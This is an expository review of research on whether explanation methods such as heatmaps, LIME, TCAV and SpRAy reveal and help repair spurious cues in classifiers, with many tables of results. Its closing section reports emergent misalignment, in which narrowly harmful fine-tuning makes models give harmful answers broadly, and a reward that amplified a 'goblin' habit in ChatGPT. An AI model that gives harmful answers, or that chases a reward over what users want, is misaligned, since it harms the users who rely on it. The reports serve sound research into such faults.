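The study also shows why testing at another hospital may not be enough to reveal a flaw. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at familiar ones. If COVID were more common among men in both datasets, a model could use sex as a shortcut and score better on the external test because of it. An explanation might reveal this, but sex affects much of an X-ray, so it would be harder to recognise in a heatmap than a marker would.

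### Which faults heatmaps show

Published discoveries don't show how many faults the researchers missed. To count those, someone has to plant faults and see which ones people find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in their 2020 paper, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, with several kinds of fault and more than a dozen ways of making heatmaps, including LIME.

| Planted fault | What the heatmaps showed |
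|---|---|
| **All birds on sky, all dogs in front of bamboo** | The background, as they should |
| **Wrong labels on 10% of training images** | Almost the same as with correct labels |
| **Upper layers of the network reset to random values** | No visible change with several methods |
| **Images of a kind absent from training** | Sometimes much the same as from a model trained on such images |

The heatmaps revealed the first fault, a spurious cue. But every image in that experiment contained the cue, and the researchers knew where to look.

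In a user study, 54 people played the role of quality testers for a company selling software that recognises dog breeds. The testers saw images, predictions and heatmaps, and rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Depending on the heatmap method, the median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model and 2 or 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds. Most testers noticed that the second model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it.

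The testers rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1 or 2, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Checking predictions doesn't reveal that a model relies on a spurious cue if it still classifies the test images correctly. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely more on explanations in tasks where they can't judge the predictions themselves.

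### Testing people with and without a hint

A second study, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), addressed unknown cues directly. The team trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In each task, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

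To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they took images that it assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how often the prediction changed to the cue's class. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. They then compared explanations in three ways:

- Detection of a known cue compares a faulty model's explanation of an image with the cue to an ideal explanation that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
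- Cause for concern compares a faulty model's explanation of an image without the cue to a sound model's explanation of the same image. A high value is bad, because someone who sees only such images would have no reason to worry.
- False alarm compares a sound model's explanation of an image with the cue to a faulty model's. A high value is bad, because the sound model would look faulty.

The researchers scored heatmaps with a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2–0.4 is weak, 0.5–0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives results for the hand X-rays with two of the four heatmap methods they tested.

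| | Tag, SmoothGrad | Tag, Guided Backprop | Blur, SmoothGrad | Blur, Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection of a known cue** | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| **Cause for concern** | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| **False alarm** | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Guided Backprop was best at highlighting a known tag, but its heatmaps for sound and faulty models were also the most alike. Neither method worked for the blur, even when the researchers knew what to look for. Blur affects the whole background, so even if a heatmap highlighted the background, a reader could not tell whether the blur or the objects there mattered.

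The researchers also tested TCAV, a concept activation method that measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user defines with example images. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when they supplied those as concepts, but it did not detect reliance on the blur. When they supplied only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, its results did not differ significantly between faulty and sound models. TCAV did not raise false alarms, but it could only test for concepts that someone had thought to supply.

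Influence functions had a similar limitation. When the model was faulty and the test image had the tag, more of the highest-ranked training images had the tag too. To notice this, a developer would have to start with a tagged image and recognize the tag as the feature the images shared. The highest-ranked images also came from the correct class more often for faulty models, which could make such a model look better.

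Finally, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate dog-breed models, again from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants, chosen at random, about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| | Sound model, no hint | Sound model, hint | Faulty model, no hint | Faulty model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
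| **SmoothGrad heatmaps** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **TCAV** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Influential examples** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation led people to reject the faulty model unless they had a hint. Even then, only TCAV did, and only for visible cues. This is the most direct evidence against using these explanations to find unknown flaws.

The explanations may still have affected the ratings, however. Without a hint, people who saw heatmaps or TCAV results gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 and the sound model a 4. People without explanations gave both models a 4. A slightly lower rating could be useful if it led a developer to investigate further, but it would not identify what to repair.

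Methods that find concepts automatically could remove the need for a hint. One such method, ACE, divides images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. In Adebayo and colleagues' tests, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and did not work for the stripes or blur. They did not test SpRAy, so their results do not contradict the earlier use of SpRAy to find the aeroplane padding.

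### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argued that the similarity measures were hard to interpret. When they replaced the heatmaps with random noise, the cause-for-concern value was 0.996. A high value can therefore mean that an explanation contains no information. The measures also lack a common scale for comparing heatmaps with influential examples or concepts.

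They replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models, then used explanations from 70 of each to teach the classifier to tell faulty models from sound ones. They scored the classifier by its accuracy on explanations from the other 60 models, where guessing would give 50%. The images were simple computer-generated shapes, 2D in the dSprites dataset and 3D in 3dshapes.

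| Dataset and cue | Heatmaps | Influential examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **dSprites, square in a corner** | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| **dSprites, stripe** | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| **dSprites, noise** | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| **3dshapes, square in a corner** | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| **3dshapes, stripe** | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| **3dshapes, noise** | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

The classifier could often identify a faulty model even from images without the cue. On 3dshapes, its accuracy with heatmaps was at least 98% for images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the cue's class. The researchers themselves could see no sign of the fault in those heatmaps.

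Explanations can therefore contain information about a flaw that people miss. But the classifier had learned from 70 models with the same flaw, which a developer would not have, because training them required knowing the cue. The result is a reason to look for better ways of presenting explanations, but it does not show whether such a classifier could recognise a kind of flaw it was not trained on.

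### Shift inside LIME

LIME also has a problem that is itself a form of dataset shift. The altered copies it makes of an input, such as a message with random words missing or a photograph with grey patches, may be unlike anything in the training data. A model can behave differently on such copies, so an explanation based on them may not describe how it behaves on real inputs.

*A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (Akhavan Rahnama and Boström, 2019) used the newsgroup messages from the original LIME study. For each of 717 test messages, it compared LIME's altered copies with similar messages from the training set. With 20 or more copies, a statistical test detected a difference for every message. With 200 or more, the classifier's predictions for the copies also differed from its predictions for the real messages in every case. The results were similar for all 188 ImageNet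 photographs tested.

Some difference between LIME's inputs and real data is unavoidable, since LIME deliberately makes inputs that nobody would write or photograph. More seriously, LIME's simple formula often matched the model's predictions poorly, and the match sometimes got worse as the shift increased. The newsgroup repair still worked, so an imperfect explanation can be useful. But a reader who finds nothing suspicious in LIME's output can't conclude that the model is sound.

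Akhavan Rahnama and Boström suggest using real training examples near the input instead of altered copies of it. This could make it harder to find a spurious cue that appears in every real example of a class.

### Proposing cues and testing them

Newer methods detect cues more automatically. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (September 2026) looks for concepts that recur in explanations of a classifier's predictions.

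*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested this with five planted cues, four of which the models learned to use. The method clearly identified three of those four. It detected the fourth, the sound of wind, but described it only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models that had not learned a shortcut. These results are better than those of the image studies, but the experiment had only five cues and no human users.

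Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, developed a method for text classifiers that does not start from explanations of individual predictions. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might be spurious. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as whether a sentence contains "never". The method then works in three steps:

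1. It runs the code on the training data and keeps patterns that are strongly associated with a label. The association must also appear in a separate part of the data, which removes many coincidences.
2. It checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
3. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, the method concludes that the classifier was using the pattern.

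The third step checks which correlations in the data the model uses. Ravuru and Srivastava tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. UNMASK found ten patterns in the data, including negation and words shared by both sentences. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. One pattern combined words like "always" in the first sentence with words like "never" in the second. Sentence pairs with this pattern had about ten times the odds of being a contradiction, but neither model relied on it.

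The method also detected no spurious cue in film reviews, where none was expected. It found words strongly associated with positive or negative labels, and 13 of these patterns were common enough to test. Removing them while preserving the review's opinion had no significant effect on BERT's predictions. Such words are legitimate evidence of the opinion, so a developer would be wrong to delete every word that correlates strongly with a label.

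On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, UNMASK's cues included terms for six of the eight identity groups that people had labelled in the dataset, although UNMASK had not seen those labels. It missed the terms for men and women. To test whether the cues were useful, the researchers used them as groups for Deep Feature Reweighting, the last-layer method described earlier.

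| How the groups for BERT were found | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| **No groups, standard training** | 59.0% |
| **Words most associated with a label** | 64.8% |
| **The same words after statistical checks** | 68.2% |
| **Language model's proposals without checks** | 65.1% |
| **UNMASK** | 71.8% |

An earlier study had reported 70.1% with groups that people labelled by hand. But UNMASK's advantage depended on the repair method. With another method, which trains the classifier alongside a simpler model that uses only the cues, the list of associated words gave 69.3% and UNMASK gave 66.0%.

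UNMASK can find only patterns that can be written as a short test of the text, so it can't detect a cue in the topic or style. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit may also change more than the intended pattern. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. Because the method often removes several cues at once, the measured effect can overstate the importance of each one.

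It is also unclear how many of the cues were unsuspected. Researchers had known about negation and shared words in MultiNLI for years, and a language model may have been trained on their papers. Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first stages to RewardBench2, a newer dataset of preferences between answers. In one group of tasks, length and formatting predicted which answers people had rejected. Those biases were also known, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any model had learned them from this data.

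### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would combine the strengths of these studies by giving participants several models, some sound and some with flaws they had no reason to suspect. Some of the flawed models should rely on cues that are hard to see, such as blur, and some on cues absent from published work, so that neither the participants nor a language model could know them in advance.

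One group would see explanations. A second would get the same inputs, predictions, mistakes and amount of time, but no explanations. A third could use a program like UNMASK. Everyone would have to name the flaw, not just rate the model, and the researchers would test each answer by editing inputs, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the X-ray markers. Reporting a flaw in a sound model would count against a method.

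The groups would need to be fairly large, because some people will find a flaw without explanations, as many did in the husky study. If 40% of people could find a flaw without explanations and 60% could find it with them, an experiment would need almost 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could use the sound models to check whether explanations also led to more false alarms.

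## How well do repairs guided by explanations work?

A model may still fail in deployment after a developer stops it from using one spurious cue, because other cues remain. Some repairs, like Group DRO, also require no explanations. The case for explanations therefore depends on whether the repairs they guide last and whether those repairs work better than the alternatives.

### When one repair exposes another cue

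Most tests of repairs use data with a single known cue, such as the background in Waterbirds. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that real photographs usually contain several cues, and that a repair aimed at one can make a model rely more on the others. In ImageNet's volleyball class, for example, they identify both the background and other objects as cues.

To study this, they built UrbanCars, a dataset with 8,000 training images. The model has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car has a city or country background and an object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently. Both match in 90.25% of the images, and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 images. In the rest, only one matches.

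Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the images where neither cue matches, so it can miss a decline on other images. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how far accuracy falls when only the background is unusual and when only the object is unusual. They found that even methods designed to remove shortcuts often reduced a model's reliance on one cue while increasing its reliance on the other. Alavi (2026) later tested Just Train Twice on UrbanCars in *Peel, Don't Whack*. The method eliminated the drop for unusual backgrounds but widened the drop for unusual objects to 16.4 percentage points.

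Li and colleagues also found a cue that nobody had planted. Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the validation photographs do. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every validation photograph, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. They also tested a network trained on images with altered textures, a common way to reduce reliance on texture. Its accuracy on cartons rose by 52 points, which suggests that it relied more on the watermark than the ordinary network did. But its overall accuracy fell by only 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary network, which suggests that it relied on the watermark less.

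A repair can expose another cue even if the model relies on that cue no more than before. Suppose the photographs in the 95/90 example also have a watermark that agrees with the label 85% of the time. Logistic regression gives the background a weight of 2.94, the shape 2.20 and the watermark 1.73. A photograph's total is the sum of the weights of the features that point to the right class, minus the weights of the others, and the model classifies the photograph correctly if the total is positive. The table gives the totals for photographs whose shape points to the right class.

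| Misleading cues | No repair | Watermark repaired | Background repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 6.88 | 5.14 | 3.93 |
| **Watermark** | 3.41 | 5.14 | 0.46 |
| **Background** | 0.99 | −0.75 | 3.93 |
| **Both** | −2.48 | −0.75 | 0.46 |

Before any repair, the model correctly classifies photographs in which only the background is misleading, because the shape and the watermark together outweigh the background. After the watermark is repaired, the shape alone doesn't outweigh the background, so the model gets these photographs wrong. Repairing the background instead makes every total positive, although the model still uses the watermark.

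Alavi proved that this pattern holds in a simplified model with any number of cues. Repairing more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower the accuracy of particular groups. A developer doesn't have to repair every cue, as long as the real sign outweighs all the remaining cues combined.

Real photographs gave similar results. Alavi made a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second cue. A repair aimed at the background cue raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark was misleading. Repairing the watermark cue alone lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on photographs where only the background was misleading. Repairing both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. Accuracy fell much more in networks trained from scratch on pictures of cats and dogs with four planted cues. When a repair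 removed a helpful cue from a group that still had a misleading one, the group's accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 percentage points.

Removing one spurious cue sometimes makes a model rely more on another. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, give a simple example. A real feature and two spurious cues all equal 1 in the only training example, and the target is 2. Many combinations of weights fit, and gradient descent, the usual training method, tends towards the one with the smallest sum of squares, which gives each feature a weight of 2/3. Without one of the cues, the other two features get weights of 1 each, so the remaining cue's weight is 50% higher.

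### When removing a cue lowers accuracy

Removing a cue can also make predictions worse, sometimes because the cue carries information the other features lack, as the surgical ink did. Khani and Liang showed that accuracy can fall even when the cue adds no information.

Suppose a patient's risk is 2a + 2b, where a and b measure two signs of a disease. The length of the doctor's notes is a + αb, where α is a fixed number. The model trains on a single patient with a = 1 and b = 0, so the notes have length 1 and the risk is 2.

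- Without the notes, the model with the smallest weights predicts 2a. It ignores b because it has never seen a patient with that sign.
- With the notes, the smallest weights are 1 for a and 1 for the notes. The model predicts a plus the length of the notes, which equals 2a + αb.

If α is 2, the model that uses the notes is exactly right, even for patients with sign b, so removing the notes would make its predictions worse. If α is −2, because doctors write less about patients with sign b, removing the notes improves the predictions. Removing the notes raises the error whenever α is between 0 and 4. With more than one unfamiliar sign, removing them can help some patients and harm others.

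The training data cannot show which patients will benefit, because nobody in them has the unfamiliar signs. Balancing the data does not solve the problem. Khani and Liang proved that removing a cue can raise the error even if the cue and the target are unrelated in both the training and the test data. But keeping the notes is risky if doctors elsewhere write longer ones. In Khani and Liang's setting, if the cue can change in the worst possible way, a model without it always has a lower error than one with it.

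They also trained a small network on 1,000 celebrity photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. As a cue, they supplied a label for whether the person was wearing earrings.

| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with earrings label | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| **Only earrings** | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| **Only lipstick** | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
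| **Both** | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| **Everyone** | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the label raised worst-group accuracy by almost 26 points, but accuracy fell in groups that made up about two-thirds of the people. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the model is for. This was a mild form of removal, because any earrings were still visible in the photographs.

Extra data can reduce the loss of accuracy from removing a cue. Khani and Liang used the model with the earrings label to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a model without that label on the original and new photographs. The new model's accuracy was 83.2% overall and 58.7% for people with only earrings. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, the difference between the models with and without the cue shrank as the number of training examples grew.

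### Repeating the repair

Defenders of the approach can reply that developers should repair a model repeatedly, checking new explanations after removing each cue to find the next one to remove. The newsgroup experiment partly supports this, since accuracy on the web pages rose over three rounds of deletions.

Alavi developed an automated version called PEEL. It edits the training images, for example by replacing the background, and measures how much each kind of edit changes the model's output. If a kind of edit has a larger effect than harmless edits, such as mirroring the image, the model is probably using the cue that the edit alters. PEEL checks a sample of the edited images for edits that changed the object itself, retrains the model on images with the kinds of edit that pass, and starts again. It stops when no remaining edit has a larger effect than the harmless ones. In one version,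 a language model proposes the cues by comparing captions of images that are difficult for the classifier with captions of images it classifies confidently and correctly.

On the pictures of cats and dogs, PEEL found all four planted cues in every run, roughly in order from strongest to weakest. Worst-group accuracy rose from 0% to 71.3%, about the same as when Alavi specified the cues in advance. In the Waterbirds experiment with two cues, the version with the language model usually found both in the first round. In one run, it found the watermark only in the second round, after repairing the background, which is direct evidence that a second round can reveal a cue the first one missed.

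The loop can repair only the cues that somebody or something proposes. When Alavi planted eight cues and repaired only four, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the four unrepaired cues were misleading. Bad edits can also make a repair less effective. When 5% of the edited images contained the wrong bird for their label, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after the background repair was 63.4% instead of 93.4%.

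Alavi assembled the images in these experiments from separate parts, so the program could replace a background exactly, an advantage developers rarely have. Alavi also tried making the edits with an image generator, but for only one round. There is therefore little evidence yet that repeated repair works on ordinary photographs.

### Explanation-based repairs against other methods

Delzer and Bender compared five repairs in April 2026, using few images and very strong cues.

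| Dataset | What determines the class | Spurious cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Squares (computer-generated)** | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| **Smiling (CelebA)** | Whether the person is smiling | How opaque an added watermark is |
| **Blond (CelebA)** | Hair colour | Gender |
| **Camelyon17** | Tumour in a tissue sample | The hospital's colour cast |
| **Follicles** | An ovarian follicle's stage of growth | Its size |

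Each of the first four datasets had two versions of 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, the four groups contained 490, 10, 10 and 490 images, so each class had one very small group. In the asymmetric version, the groups contained 250, 250, 490 and 10 images. A fifth of the images were used for validation, so each group of 10 had eight training images and two validation images. The Follicles dataset had 1,507 images and a correlation that nobody had added or strengthened.

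For each of these nine settings, the researchers trained one network from scratch and applied each repair to it. Two of the repairs, last-layer retraining and Group DRO, do not use explanations. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC correct the direction that represents the cue inside the network, and CFKD adds generated counterfactual images to the training data. Every method except CFKD received the correct group labels. The first table gives the average of the four group accuracies, in percent.

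| Average group accuracy | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Squares, symmetric** | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| **Squares, asymmetric** | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| **Smiling, symmetric** | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| **Smiling, asymmetric** | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
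| **Blond, symmetric** | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| **Blond, asymmetric** | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| **Camelyon17, symmetric** | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| **Camelyon17, asymmetric** | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| **Follicles** | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| **Mean** | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

The second gives worst-group accuracy for the same networks.

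| Worst-group accuracy | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Squares, symmetric** | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| **Squares, asymmetric** | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| **Smiling, symmetric** | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| **Smiling, asymmetric** | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| **Blond, symmetric** | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
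| **Blond, asymmetric** | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| **Camelyon17, symmetric** | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| **Camelyon17, asymmetric** | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| **Follicles** | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| **Mean** | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine settings and the second highest in two more. Its lead was smaller for worst-group accuracy, where it came first in four settings and averaged about three points higher than RR-ClArC. Group DRO did about as well as P-ClArC by that measure.

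On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD did not improve average group accuracy, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Last-layer retraining had the best average group accuracy on this dataset, and Group DRO had the best worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender could not find out why CFKD failed. The generated tissue samples looked plausible to them, but judging such images properly takes specialist knowledge.

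### Unequal conditions

This comparison put last-layer retraining at a serious disadvantage. Its developers recommend balanced data that the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender had no spare images and used a balanced subset of the training set. In eight of the nine settings, this subset had only 32 images. The network usually classified them almost perfectly before the repair, which left very little error to learn from. On Follicles, where the subset had 372 images and the network had not memorised them, last-layer retraining raised average group accuracy by 10.2 points and came within 1.2 points of CFKD. Group DRO probably had a similar problem, because the researchers applied it to networks that had already finished training.

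CFKD, by contrast, had an unusually good expert. A model trained on data with equal groups, rather than a person, judged the generated images, which gave CFKD information from balanced data that the other methods did not have. The researchers generated four images for every training and validation image, or about 4,000 per setting for most datasets. Labelling the cue in the 1,000 original images would take a person a quarter as many decisions as judging all the generated ones.

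Chance also affected the results a lot. With two validation images in each small group, the researchers often could not tell which version of a repair was best. When they repeated the experiment with partly wrong group labels, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on symmetric Smiling rose from 4.8% to 40.8%. Correct labels should not make a repair that much worse, so smaller differences between methods in a single setting mean little. Delzer and Bender also used only one network architecture and only one known cue per dataset, so the study doesn't show whether the repairs exposed other cues.

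RR-ClArC's success is also weaker evidence for explanations than it seems. In the main comparison, a program calculated the cue's direction from the same group labels that Group DRO received, and nobody had to read an explanation. The result suggests that correcting a concept inside the network can work better than reweighting groups when data are scarce, but it does not show that a person could have found the concept.

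The study is not fully independent either. Bender led the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, and Delzer co-wrote a 2025 follow-up. They published their code and reported CFKD's failure in detail, but other researchers still need to repeat the comparison.

### Getting the group labels from heatmaps

Developers rarely have correct group labels, so Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain them with SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into clusters. This was the part of the study where explanations had to identify the cue. SpRAy produced no usable set of labels in four of the nine settings (both versions of Blond, asymmetric Smiling and symmetric Camelyon17). For the other five, the table shows how many of the images SpRAy assigned to each group had the correct cue label.

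| Setting | Small groups | Large groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Squares, symmetric** | 100%, 81.8% | 100%, 99.8% |
| **Squares, asymmetric** | 100% | 99.2%, 98.4%, 99.8% |
| **Smiling, symmetric** | 20.0%, 58.3% | 99.1%, 99.4% |
| **Camelyon17, asymmetric** | 81.8% | 71.3%, 64.5%, 99.8% |
| **Follicles** | 76.1%, 63.4% | 87.3%, 96.5% |

SpRAy worked well only for the simplest cue, the brightness of the background. On symmetric Smiling, it put 30 images in a group that should have had ten, and only six of the 30 belonged there.

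These labels took a lot of work because automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups. The researchers tried many settings, plotted the results and marked the clusters by hand. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubted that someone who did not could have obtained the same labels.

SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a pattern other than the known cue. It grouped some Camelyon17 images by a black bar across the picture, which happened to occur in only one class, and it grouped the Blond photographs by background colour. These groupings did not help label the known cue, but the networks may have been using these patterns, in which case SpRAy had found cues that nobody had planted. Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this against.

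In the five settings where the researchers could use SpRAy's labels, the repairs lost less accuracy than the label errors might suggest. Mean average group accuracy fell from 79.1% to 75.8% for RR-ClArC, from 77.6% to 74.3% for P-ClArC, from 71.0% to 70.2% for Group DRO and from 69.6% to 65.7% for last-layer retraining. Individual results could be much worse, as on Follicles, where RR-ClArC scored 68.8%, lower than the uncorrected network.

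### Results with more data

Methods without explanations did better in Alavi's experiments, which used larger datasets and networks already trained on ImageNet. The table compares worst-group accuracy for standard training, the best method using group labels, and PEEL with cues proposed by a language model. Spawrious is a set of computer-generated pictures of dogs with misleading backgrounds, in an easier and a harder version.

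| Dataset | Standard training | Best method with group labels | PEEL, exact edits | PEEL, generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds with watermark** | 66.5% | 89.6% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| **Waterbirds** | 74.1% | 92.2% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| **UrbanCars** | 20.0% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| **CelebA (hair colour)** | 44.8% | 89.9% | – | 42.8% |
| **Spawrious, easier** | 55.1% | 80.1% | – | 73.2% |
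| **Spawrious, harder** | 34.1% | 44.1% | – | 46.5% |

PEEL beat every method that used group labels when its edits were exact, but with generated edits it did worse than the best of those methods on five of the six datasets. The language model usually identified the right cue, but the image generator often failed to change it. Only 14–43% of the accepted edits meant to replace a background did so.

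CFKD and PEEL both depend on an image generator, but CFKD did well in Delzer and Bender's study and PEEL's generated edits did not do well in Alavi's. The two studies used different generators, and they gave the competing method, last-layer retraining, different amounts of data. It had 32 memorised images in most of Delzer and Bender's settings but ample data in Alavi's. Group labels may therefore be more useful when each group has hundreds of images, and generated images may be more useful when a group has fewer than ten. This is a guess, because neither study varied the amount of data alone.

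### What a fair comparison would need

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that researchers rarely compare a repair with similar ones, and that the methods assume different things about the data and what the developer knows. Some methods need group labels and others need an expert's judgement, so giving them all the same data would not be enough. It would be fairer to give each method the same amount of an expert's time. One team could spend ten hours labelling groups, another judging generated images, a third reading heatmaps, and a fourth finding new photographs for the small groups. The experts should be people, so that their mistakes and fatigue affect the results.

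The researchers would need enough validation images from each group to choose between models. With about 100 images per group, they could measure each group's accuracy to within ten percentage points. They would also need to tune every method with equal care and repeat the training several times.

The data should contain several cues, some of them unknown to the teams, and the researchers should report accuracy for every group. According to the survey, the usual tests mainly confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut, not that it uses meaningful features instead. The final test should therefore use images from a new source, such as a hospital that supplied no training data. Delzer and Bender's test images came from the same collections as their training images, so their results show how well the repairs handled a different mix of groups, but not how the networks would perform at another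 hospital.

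## Can the training data of language models be repaired this way?

People improved the newsgroup classifier by deleting about 200 words from its training messages. A language model trains on far more text than anyone could read, and its users ask about almost anything. Developers usually train it in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example conversations, and preference training teaches it to favour the kinds of answers raters preferred. A repair could change the data used in any of these stages.

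Fine-tuning examples often cover a narrow range of subjects, so a model in use receives many prompts unlike them. The examples may not determine how the model should respond to these prompts. If every example gives bad advice about cars, the rules "give bad advice about cars" and "give bad advice" fit the data equally well. This is a form of underspecification, as when every wolf in a set of training photos stands in snow.

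Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code or incorrect medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) produced it by fine-tuning the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They asked the model 44 questions, including how to put out a pan of burning oil and what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model judged about 45% of the answers misaligned, up from fewer than 5% before fine-tuning.

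Emergent misalignment is a convenient test of data repair because the dataset is small enough for researchers to change it and retrain the model many times. But the harm an example does can depend on its context. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when the training prompts explained that the code was for teaching.

### OpenAI's goblins

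OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the repair of a less serious fault in ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the two words asked colleagues to include them in their investigation.

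The habit grew with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at where the words occurred. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions of goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with that personality as without it.

OpenAI had trained the personality with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for each answer and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well. The researchers used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage a nerdy style was higher for answers containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

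This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not those in other responses. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop strengthened the habit, because answers that contained the words became examples for later fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

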